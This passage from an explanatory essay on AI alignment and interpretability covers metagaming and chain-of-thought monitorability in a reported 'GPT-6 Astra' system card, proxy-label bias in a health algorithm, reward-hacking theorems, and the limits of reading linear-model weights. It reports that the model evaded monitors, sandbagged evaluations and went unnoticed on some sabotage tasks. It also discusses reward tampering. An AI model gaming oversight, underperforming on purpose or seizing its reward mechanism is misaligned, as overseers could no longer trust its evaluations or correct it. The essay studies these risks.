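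Evidence is growing that models respond to signs that they are being tested. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (October 2025), Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that signs of situational awareness, meaning a model's grasp of what it is and what is happening to it, had "jumped" in the company's Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it instead of only doing the task. In the worse cases, which OpenAI calls oversight gaming, the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test result.

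### Written reasoning that reveals less

OpenAI could detect metagaming because current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Monitoring this text has been one of the most useful methods for people who can't read the weights, since it may expose a plan before the model acts on it. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". It also warned that monitoring would become less reliable if models learned to reshape or obscure their reasoning when they knew someone was watching.

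GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September, is harder to monitor. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* quotes the system card on a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. In one evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a further finding that monitorability was significantly lower than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9 per cent on OpenAI's measure of how well a model can control its own chain of thought, up from 16.1 per cent for Sol.

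When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly in evaluations without detection and sometimes got through sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Nanda had given a similar reason for trusting written reasoning, which was that a model would probably have to write down its intermediate steps on tasks at the limit of its ability. But that limit moves as models improve, and *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that Astra can do much more than Sol without writing any reasoning.

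Astra also seems to behave better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. Astra may have misbehaved less, or its misbehaviour may have been harder to see. The first explanation is more natural, because the evasion appeared largely in tests where OpenAI had told the model to evade, and Astra also did better in OpenAI's other alignment evaluations. But those evaluations also test behaviour. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's account of the evaluations' limitations, adding that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

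OpenAI still wants to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring, but it concludes that developers also need auditing methods that go beyond it. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company's ability to rely on such monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

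## The view that choosing the objective stays hard even for a readable model

Better auditing might reveal what a model pursues, but somebody would still have to decide what it should pursue. People who hold the third position think readability helps least with this part of alignment. Developers can rarely train a model directly on what they want, so they use a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for it. If a model had perfectly learned a bad proxy, reading it would only confirm that the training had worked, as with the bank-account system.

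The pneumonia model seems to count against this view, because people learned by reading it that its objective was wrong for the hospitals' purpose. But the mistake had produced a single rule that someone with medical knowledge could recognize as dangerous, and a wrong objective doesn't always produce such an obvious sign.

### A health algorithm that predicted costs

American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. Patients with a risk score at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors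 considered the others above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The team simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatic places from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

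The software did not use race as an input. The problem came from the label its developers had trained it to predict, which was each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Sicker patients generally cost more, so costs are a plausible stand-in for need. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, on average, than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but the likely reasons for the gap include difficulties with transport, work and child care, as well as discrimination and distrust of the health system.

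The software forecast costs well. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The model predicted what its developers had trained it to predict, so inner alignment had gone well and the failure was one of outer alignment.

Readable weights might not have exposed the problem. Suppose the developers had used a linear model with a weight for each diagnosis, drug and procedure. Each weight would estimate how much that item added to the next year's costs, and a reviewer could confirm that the estimates were right. No weight would stand for race, and none would need to look as strange as the asthma weight, because most illnesses do raise costs. The reviewer couldn't repair the model by changing a few weights, since cost data contain no record of the care that patients needed and didn't get. A thoughtful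 reviewer might notice how much the model depended on past spending and ask whether spending measures need, but anyone who had read a one-line description of the label could have asked the same question.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models using the same method and inputs but different labels. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

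| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did reasonably well even on the outcomes it wasn't trained to predict, and a developer could have defended any of the three labels. But the choice of label almost doubled the proportion of Black patients in the group. Doctors' judgement did little to correct the original software. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

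The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined health with costs. With the same inputs and training process, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

People can correct a wrong objective without interpreting any weights. In this case, they compared the scores with a better measure of what they wanted, the count of chronic conditions. This works only where a better measure exists, and even that count is a proxy, because someone who never sees a doctor receives no diagnoses.

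### When a proxy is safe to optimize

A proxy doesn't have to match the true objective in every detail to be useful, so one might hope that a roughly correct one would be safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, investigated how close the match has to be. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

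J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns under the true reward function, and J₂(π) is the same for the proxy. Switching from π′ to π would then raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward. If no pair of policies has this property, the proxy is *unhackable*. It may still give two policies equal scores when one is better, but it never scores the worse one higher.

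Two kinds of proxy reward function are obviously unhackable. An *equivalent* proxy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. A *trivial* proxy gives every policy the same score, so it is safe but useless. This leaves the question of whether any other proxy is unhackable.

The answer depends on a simple fact about expected return:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

The sum runs over every state s and action a. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy does so on average, with later occasions usually counting for less. The objective is a weighted sum, with the frequencies as features and the rewards as weights, so it is as transparent as any linear model, even if the policy is a network that nobody can read.

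A proxy objective can rank every action correctly and still favor a worse policy. Consider an agent that chooses once among three actions, A, B and C, with true values of 0, 1 and 10 and proxy values of 0, 9 and 10. Switching from a policy that picks A half the time and C half the time to one that always picks B raises the expected proxy value from 5 to 9 but lowers the expected true value from 5 to 1.

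If a proxy keeps the values of A and C at 0 and 10 but values B at b, it is safe only when b is 1. Always choosing B is truly worth 1, the same as choosing C one time in ten and A otherwise. If b is more than 1, the agent could choose C slightly more than one time in ten, which would be truly better than always choosing B but score worse. If b is less than 1, the agent could choose C slightly less than one time in ten, which would be truly worse than always choosing B but score better. People can add a constant to all the proxy values or multiply them all by a positive number, but any other change makes the proxy hackable or trivial.

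The general theorem rests on the same idea. Each weighted sum of the frequencies increases fastest in some direction. Unless two sums share that direction, a small change of policy can raise one and lower the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies leaves room to move in every direction, any non-trivial pair of rewards that is unhackable on that set must be equivalent on it. The set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, leaves such room. The proof makes no assumption about how the environment responds to actions, and it applies whether the policy is a network or a table.

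The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that already score well. In the example, the best possible proxy score is 10. An agent that chooses C 90 per cent of the time and A otherwise scores 9 on both measures. Switching to B 90 per cent of the time and C otherwise raises the proxy score to 9.1 but cuts the true value to 1.9. Restricting the agent to almost deterministic policies doesn't help either, although the harm may then be small. If the agent picks B 99 per cent of the time and splits the rest equally between A and C, moving to B alone raises the proxy score from 8.96 to 9 and lowers the true value from 1.04 to 1.

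The definition is very strict, since that last case counts as hacking although the loss is only 0.04. It's also symmetrical, so a proxy for washing dishes counts as hackable for giving a low score to a policy that solves climate change, even though a dishwashing robot is unlikely to come across that policy in training. A hackable proxy need not lead to harm. In the A, B, C example, an optimizer that found the best proxy score would always choose C, which is truly best as well.

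Experiments give a rough idea of how often optimizing a proxy reward causes harm. Skalse and colleagues cite work in which researchers built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings, and optimizing them led to reward hacking in five. In some experiments the true reward rises with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising, so early success is a poor guide to what more training will do.

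The theorem is also a problem for Drexler's hope that narrow tasks are safer. A reward for a narrow task is a proxy for everything else people care about, and because the two aren't equivalent, the reward must be hackable over all stochastic policies. The theorem doesn't undermine Drexler's other measures, because they limit what a system can do instead of relying on its reward. Skalse and colleagues likewise recommend limiting the available policies or the amount of optimization, or not optimizing a reward at all.

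### Finite sets of policies and learned world models

There is an exception when the agent has only a finite number of policies. If the agent in the example must pick one action outright, it has three policies, and both measures rank them in the same order. A cruder proxy with values of 0, 0 and 10 would also be safe because, although it ties A and B, it never ranks a worse action above a better one.

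Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean: attic, bedroom or kitchen. Each is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. But if it rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth half as much. A proxy can also safely treat the rooms as equal if they are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if the kitchen is worth 3, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two together.

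A second theorem showed that, for any finite set of policies in which at least two differ in how often they take some action, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The proof starts from the true reward and gradually changes it towards one that would reverse the ranking of some pair of policies. Just before the ranking reverses, the pair must be tied, and the reward at that point is the unhackable proxy. Finding a proxy this way requires already knowing the true reward.

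*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this theorem, which fails if the action frequencies of all the policies lie on a single line. The simplest case is a set of two policies. A non-trivial proxy must rank one above the other, so if the true reward does too, the proxy either matches its ranking or reverses it. The theorem holds once its statement excludes such cases, and the correction doesn't affect the result about stochastic policies.

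The same paper extends the argument from rewards to world models, which are agents' learned estimates of what their actions will lead to. A world model is exploitable if one policy does better than another according to the model but worse in the real environment. An agent with exactly the right objective could therefore still choose badly, because it had found a plan that worked only in its world model.

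The earlier proof doesn't apply here, because expected return isn't a weighted sum of the probabilities in a world model. But in a finite environment, expected return is always a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. If two such functions always increase in the same direction within one region, they must rank all policies the same way. The paper uses this to show that exploitation is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. Limiting the policies to a finite set can avoid this problem for rewards, but it doesn't always work for world models. The paper gives a counterexample in which every alternative world model is trivial, equivalent or exploitable.

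*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* has a more encouraging result when only losses above a chosen size count. It derives a planning horizon within which an agent can safely rely on its model. Readability may also be more useful for world models than for rewards, because people can compare a readable world model with observations but have no instrument that measures what they truly value.

### Objectives that leave something out

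The theorem about stochastic policies holds very widely but shows only that a proxy could lead to harm. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) make stronger assumptions and reach a stronger conclusion. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so getting more of one eventually means having less of another. A robot optimizes a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

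If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy must be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could get a higher score by reducing an omitted attribute further and using the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply this to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

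Suppose, for simplicity, that no attribute can fall below zero and that the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7. The proxy score is 2 and utility is 16. As the system optimizes the proxy, it may pass through a state where all four are 5, which gives the highest possible utility, 20. Someone who watched only up to this point would think the proxy excellent. But the proxy score there is only 10, so the system continues until revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.07 and the other two are zero. The proxy score and utility are then both about 14.1, so utility is lower than at the start.

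The loss in this example is limited because the attributes can't fall below zero. A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss is unlimited. Suppose that, for any level of utility, the possible states that reach it form a bounded region. Then fully optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Among all states with at least the chosen level of utility, one has the highest proxy score. From there the robot can still raise the score by sacrificing more of something the proxy omits, which takes utility below that level.

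The people in this model can't see how the robot works, but the result wouldn't change if they could, because it holds for every path that fully optimizes the proxy. Seeing the path in advance would help only if it led them to stop the robot or change its instructions.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend penalizing the robot for its impact on the world, including on things its main objective doesn't mention. They also recommend updating the proxy at regular intervals as conditions change, which in theory can produce gains even if the robot takes the worst available path. Under both remedies, people keep revising the objective, and a readable model could help them notice when it needs revision.

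Letting a system learn the objective from people's choices might also avoid omissions, but it introduces other errors. People often choose things as a means to something else, such as an umbrella to stay dry, and an observer could mistake the means for the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that, in a small constructed example, a standard method of learning rewards confuses the two. Even if the confusion is slight, the policy that maximizes the learned reward is severely misaligned. The result concerns one example, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is.

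Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, goes further and doubts that there is a well-defined target to learn. People disagree about what they want, it's hard to infer from their behaviour, and it changes over time. AI systems may cause some of the change. For example, people who talk to AI systems constantly may become more willing to let them act independently. The systems would then be more acceptable by a standard they had helped to change.

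He also describes a case where people could see exactly what they were changing. Some language software represents words as lists of numbers, and researchers devised a way to remove gender stereotypes from these lists. They removed the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". They could find and edit both links, but they still had to decide which one was a stereotype.

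Großmann accepts that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. The repair of the health algorithm supports this, because nobody had to settle what human values are before choosing a better label. The disagreement is mainly about systems that act in many situations their designers haven't considered.

### Whether the objective has to be right

These arguments suggest that developers need an objective that stays correct however hard a system optimizes it. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*, Alex Turner argues that they don't need one and should stop looking for it. He agrees that such an objective would be extremely hard to find. Nobody has written one even for a task as simple as duplicating a strawberry and then doing nothing else. He is 95 per cent confident that any objective for a real-world task would have loopholes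 that a superintelligent system could exploit.

On his account, a reward changes a network during training by strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action. He compares the reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws off the ground. This reward is a good way to train the dog, even though it would be wrong as a statement of the final goal, since the trainer doesn't want a dog that lifts its paws as often as possible.

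Turner points to people as evidence. The brain has its own reward circuitry, but a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't maximizing its output. When somebody does maximize it, the result can be terrible. Turner cites a woman with an electrode in her brain for chronic pain, who found the stimulation so pleasurable that she neglected her family and hygiene to keep pressing the button. He argues that human values came from a reward system that didn't express those values well and that people didn't fully adopt as their goal. He also thinks that an AI system could have many values, as people do, and could treat us well even if some of them didn't match ours.

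Turner's argument seriously challenges the idea that a flawed proxy dooms a system, and it's compatible with the theorems. Skalse and colleagues ask whether any pair of policies would reveal a conflict between the proxy and the true reward, whereas Turner is concerned with the policies that training produces. Skalse and colleagues even give advice similar to Turner's: they recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a safe setting and then validating the policy before deployment, instead of treating the reward as a specification to optimize.

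The human example shows that decent values can arise in this way, but not that they reliably do, since plenty of adults neglect their own children. Turner doesn't claim that alignment is easy. He thinks the central problem is to predict and control how training signals shape what a system comes to value. Opacity therefore matters again, because developers would have to know what values training was producing.

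His argument also helps less with simple models. When developers fit a linear model to plenty of data, the label largely determines the weights, so the model learns any error in the label. Nobody could have expected a linear version of the health software, trained on costs, to rank patients by need. A network, by contrast, can end up with an objective that is better or worse than the one it was trained on.

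### Using interpretability to improve the objective

Another reply accepts the distinction between outer and inner alignment but denies that each needs a separate solution. An ordinary reward depends only on what a system does. If developers punish a system whenever they catch it lying, it might learn not to lie or not to get caught, and both lessons fit the same rewards. With a tool that could recognize lying inside the network, they could punish the lie itself. Interpretability would then help with both problems, because the objective would be closer to what the developers wanted and the system would be less likely to learn the wrong lesson.

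Reward tampering is a deeper reason to doubt that inner and outer alignment are separate problems. Suppose a system realizes it could take over the mechanism that delivers its reward and set the reward as high as it liked. The better it had learned to predict reward, the more attractive this plan would be. By the usual definition, training that made the plan attractive would improve the system's inner alignment, even though its developers would strongly object to the plan. Someone who could read the system's goals could compare them directly with the developers' intentions and ignore the reward.

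This weakens the view that readability doesn't help with outer alignment. But if developers use a detector to punish lies, the network might learn to hide them, which is the danger Olah and Christiano described. The developers would also have to decide that they wanted to prevent lying, and when to allow exceptions. They would still need "something to align to", as ARC says of its own methods.

### Pointing a model at a concept it already has

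In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes redirecting a network's search process, which would change what choosing an objective involves. If the network had already learned the concept of "what the user intends" from its data, people wouldn't have to write a formula for it. They would still have to find the concept in the network, or describe their target using concepts the network had.

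Some targets would probably be easier than others. Wentworth guesses that a network is more likely to have a convenient representation of "user intention" or "human mimicry" than of "human values". He would prefer a target where a system aimed slightly wrong would still let people correct it. He also expects that developers would have to redirect the search repeatedly during training, before a misaligned system had time to develop.

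Rohin Shah, one of the commenters who doubted that networks contain such a search process, points out that a network can't examine every possible plan. It may consider ten plans or a million, and most of its intelligence may lie in how it comes up with them. Changing the standard it uses to choose among them would do little good if it had generated them all to serve the old goal.

Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to a destination is a useful guide whatever the destination. He also points out that people redirect their own planning all the time, citing a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Shah came to accept that the plan might work for one possible design, but he still expects real systems to be more specialized.

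Even if the redirection worked, a network's concept could differ from the one people had in mind. The concept would then be another proxy when used as an objective, and the theorems would apply to it as they do to a written formula. Wentworth sees this danger in aiming a superintelligent system slightly wrong, though he thinks it may matter less for moderately intelligent ones.

For the health algorithm, his idea surprisingly favors the more complicated model. A linear model that predicts costs contains only its inputs and their weights, so if none of the inputs measures how ill a patient is, no part of the model represents illness. A network might form an internal estimate of illness to help predict costs, and if people could find that estimate, they could rank patients by it instead. But the network would have learned about illness from insurance claims, which record only the care that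 patients received, so its estimate might be too low for the same patients whom the original software overlooked.

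## Whether linear models are easier to understand

The pneumonia researchers chose logistic regression because they could see and correct its weights. Lipton disputes the common view that linear models are readable almost by definition. A weighted sum of five familiar quantities is easy to read, but a linear model can also have thousands of inputs, or inputs that mean nothing to most readers.

### Size, units and meaning

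Some linear models are too large for anyone to step through in a reasonable time, so they fail Lipton's test of simulatability. People may disagree about what is reasonable, but only within limits, because people calculate slowly. A linear model that reads handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels, with one weighted sum for each of the ten digits, has 7,850 parameters. At five seconds per multiplication, a person would need almost eleven hours to classify one image. The same person could run the eleven-parameter network for "if p then q, otherwise r" in a few minutes. Lipton concludes that linear models are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a very large one may be less transparent than a compact network.

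One remedy is the lasso, a fitting method that shortens the sum by setting many weights to exactly zero. But the shorter sum can also mislead. Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023) point out in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* that when two inputs are correlated, such methods may drop the cause and keep the effect.

A linear model also fails Lipton's test of decomposability if its inputs are anonymous codes or elaborate combinations of the original measurements. Even a familiar input can have a puzzling weight, as in Lipton's example of a model that predicts flu from vaccination and other facts about a patient. If the inputs don't include old age, infancy or weak immunity, vaccination may partly stand in for them and get a positive weight, as though it raised the risk. Adding those inputs can turn the weight negative. Both models may be correctly fitted, but interpreting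 the weight on vaccination requires knowing the other inputs.

Weights also depend on units. Huber and colleagues imagine a rule that diagnoses cancer when

0.3 × (tumour area in mm²) + 0.4 × (shape score) + 0.5 × (percentage growth) > 10

Whether growth seems to count for more than area depends on the units. If doctors measure the area in square centimetres instead, area's weight becomes 30 and every diagnosis stays the same. Statisticians can put weights on a common scale, but Huber and colleagues argue that the methods for doing so bring in assumptions that are often hard to justify. They also object that a sum of area, shape and growth has no physical meaning. That objection seems weaker, because the total can still be meaningful, for instance as the log odds of cancer.

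Linear models have a clear advantage in algorithmic transparency, because people can prove that their training will reach a single solution but have no such guarantee for a deep network on a new problem. However, this proof doesn't help people understand a linear model with 7,850 weights.

### Large weights on inputs that carry no signal

A linear model can be small, with familiar inputs in the same units, and its weights can still give the wrong impression. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show this with two sensors that record brain activity:

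x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Here s is the signal that researchers want to recover, and d is noise, such as the patient's heartbeat. The second sensor picks up only the noise. The best linear model subtracts it from the first:

x₁ − x₂ = (s + d) − d = s

The weights are therefore 1 and −1. Someone who measured importance by the size of the weights would conclude that the signal was equally strong at both sensors, although x₂ contains none of it.

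A linear model can even give the larger weight to an input that looks useless. In a second example, the average reading at the first sensor is 1.5 for one class of recordings and −1.5 for the other. The average at the second sensor is the same for both classes, but the noise at the two sensors is correlated. Readings from the first sensor have a correlation of 0.83 with the correct class, and readings from the second have a correlation of only 0.04. The best linear classifier raises the correlation to 0.92 by giving the second sensor twice the weight of the first. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

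They propose replacing each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. If s and d are independent, x₂ has zero covariance with the output s, so the corrected figure for the second sensor is zero. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses this correction because raw weights may serve only to cancel correlated noise. Similar effects appear in clinical data. *Cognitive functioning and nausea as stage-specific drivers of quality of life*, which follows breast cancer patients, reports a positive weight from nausea to later general health. The paper attributes this to correlated predictors and warns against interpreting it as causal.

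In the two-sensor example, the weights are misleading about the brain, but they accurately show that the model depends on x₂. If an engineer set the weight on x₂ to zero because heartbeats have nothing to do with the signal, the output would change from s to s + d and get worse. People who want to correct a model therefore need to know why it uses an input as well as how much, and the weights show only how much.

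Nonlinear models have the same difficulty, and some popular tools for explaining them inherit it directly. LIME, for example, explains one output of a network by fitting a linear model to the network's behaviour near that input. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, test such tools on a case with two signals:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

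The correct answer depends only on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, so the best classifier uses the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). Near any particular input, the best linear approximation gives x₃ the weight on x₂ minus the weight on x₁. This is usually not zero, so LIME and two similar methods treat x₃ as important even though it is pure noise. Gjølbye and colleagues apply a version of the covariance correction near each input, which reduces the importance of x₃ almost to zero but needs enough representative training data there. Without a correction, a linear approximation of a network can be wrong about the data in the same way as a linear model.

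### What people do with visible weights

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested whether people make better use of a model when they can see its weights. Across four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups of about 250. One group had no model. Each of the other four had a model that used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and saw either the model's weights or only a box labelled "model". Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The researchers made the two models agree on nearly all the apartments, so that any difference in people's behaviour would come from the presentation. After practising on ten apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict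 for each of twelve new ones. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

Seeing the weights helped people guess the predictions of the two-input model. But people who saw all eight weights of the larger model guessed least accurately, worse even than people who saw no weights. Their average error was $129,000 larger than that of people who saw the two-input model's weights, for apartments that sold for $1.2 million on average. So even eight weights may be too many for a casual reader.

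Better guesses didn't lead to better decisions. Participants would have been more accurate on ordinary apartments if they had copied the model's predictions. Yet people who saw the two-input model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model with its weights hidden.

The last two apartments tested whether people could spot the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model priced it at $1.5 million, which was almost certainly far too high. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this price than people who couldn't, and those with the clear two-input model gave an average estimate of $1.48 million. The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the weights made larger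 errors on it than people who saw a closed box, and the group with no model did better than either.

A second experiment, with 750 people and prices at a tenth of the New York level, had much the same results. In a third, 1,000 people estimated every price for themselves before they saw a model, and visible weights no longer made the model's mistakes harder to correct. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted earlier participants from the odd layouts. They tested this on another 800 people, some of whom saw a red message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model if they didn't see the message, but made no significant difference if they did.

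The participants were laypeople who spent a short time with one kind of model, so the results may not apply to engineers or doctors. In an earlier version of the paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues explain that they designed the odd apartments by looking at the weights, which showed that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms regardless of the apartment's other features. This flaw would have been harder to find if the weights had been hidden. Visible weights therefore helped the researchers, who were looking for a fault, but hindered the participants, who had to notice it while doing something else. A developer who inspects a model before release is more like the researchers.

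### The work of explaining one decision

A different way to compare models is to ask how much work a computer must do to explain them. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare perceptrons, which are linear models with a threshold, with multilayer networks of relu units. Every input is either on or off, and every output is yes or no. They study four queries about a model's decision:

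- *Smallest change*: can someone change the answer by switching at most k inputs?
- *Checking a sufficient reason*: if a given set of inputs keep their present values, does the answer stay the same whatever the other inputs are?
- *Smallest sufficient reason*: is there a set of at most k inputs that guarantees the answer in this way?
- *Counting completions*: with the values of some inputs fixed, how many settings of the others give a yes?

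Suppose a perceptron has weights 4, 2, 1 and 1 and answers yes when the score is at least 5. With all four inputs on, the score is 8. Switching off the input with weight 4 lowers the score to 4, so one switch is enough to change the answer. For a larger perceptron, a computer can find the fewest switches needed by ranking the inputs by how much each supports the current answer, then switching them in that order until the answer changes. It doesn't have to try combinations, because each input contributes the same amount whatever the others do.

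The same ranking gives the smallest sufficient reason. If only the first input is sure to stay on, the score could fall to 4, which is too low. If the first two stay on, the score can't fall below 6, so those two inputs guarantee a yes. Checking a proposed reason is just as easy. For example, the last three inputs guarantee a score of only 4, so they are not sufficient.

In a network, the effect of one input can depend on all the others, so the ranking no longer works. Relu units can also act as logical operators. When x and y are each 0 or 1, relu(1 − x) computes "not x" and relu(x + y − 1) computes "x and y". A network can therefore encode any logical formula, and answering a question about the network can be as hard as solving a difficult logic puzzle.

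Computer scientists classify problems by how the work of solving them grows with the problem's size. A problem takes *polynomial time* if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of that size. For a problem in *NP*, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, such as a list of inputs to switch, even if finding one is hard. For a problem in *coNP*, it can quickly check a counterexample, such as a setting of the other inputs that changes the answer. Solving a problem in *Σ₂ᵖ* means both finding a set of inputs and ruling out every counterexample to it. Solving a problem in *#P* means counting the solutions. A problem is *complete* for a class if it is as hard as any other problem in it. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for the complete problems in NP, coNP, Σ₂ᵖ or #P.

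Barceló and colleagues proved these results:

| Query | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Linear models are easier than neural networks on three of the four queries. The fourth, counting, is hard for both because a computer can't get the total from a ranking of the inputs. In the example, if the first input stays on, seven of the eight settings of the others give a yes. But a hundred free inputs have about a million trillion trillion settings, and a great many may fall just above or below the threshold. Counting the settings that give a yes amounts to a well-known knapsack problem, which is to find how many different selections from a set of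 items fit within a weight limit.

Counting is in some respects easier for a perceptron than for a network, although the table shows a tie. If a perceptron's weights are small whole numbers, a computer can add the inputs one at a time and record how many selections give each total. In the example, the totals run from 0 to 8, and 7 of the 16 selections reach 5 or more. This method becomes impractical only when the weights have so many digits that there are too many possible totals to track. Even then, a computer can quickly estimate the count for a perceptron to within any chosen percentage. Under standard assumptions, no computer can do this quickly for networks in general.

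The same approach gives no simple ranking of all types of model. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, counting is easy but finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete.

### Explaining every decision at once

Ruling out bad behaviour requires knowing about more than one of a model's decisions. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) ask which input features are enough to determine a model's output in every case. Checking whether a given set of features suffices is coNP-complete for both perceptrons and multilayer networks.

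For example, suppose the weights are 4, 2, 2 and 1 and the threshold is 6. The last input has a weight but can never affect the answer, because it would matter only if the others added up to exactly 5, and they always add up to an even number. If the threshold were 5, the last input would matter whenever the others added up to 4. To find out whether an input ever matters, a person may have to work out whether any selection of the other weights adds up to a particular total, which is a famously hard problem when there are many weights with many digits.

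For these global questions, a network's extra layers don't put the problem in a harder complexity class. Linear models still have an advantage on other global questions. A computer can quickly determine whether switching a particular input would always change a perceptron's answer, but for networks this problem is coNP-complete. A reader also may not need to know whether an input is completely irrelevant, because a small weight already shows that switching the input can never move the score by much.

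Many of the possible cases may also be unrealistic. A count of completions for a medical model might include patients who are both infants and over eighty. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) considers explanations that use a second model to recognize realistic inputs and ignore the rest. How hard it is to explain the first model then depends largely on the second. For instance, a simple decision tree might be enough to tell images of 0 from images of 1, but recognizing whether an image shows a digit at all might take a deep network. Finding a sufficient reason is easy for the tree alone but becomes NP-hard when the network is added. Amir and colleagues prove that networks and decision trees can combine both tasks in a single model of the same type, but that linear classifiers can't unless P equals NP. A linear model may therefore need a second, less readable model before its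 explanations are useful.

### Worst cases and trained networks

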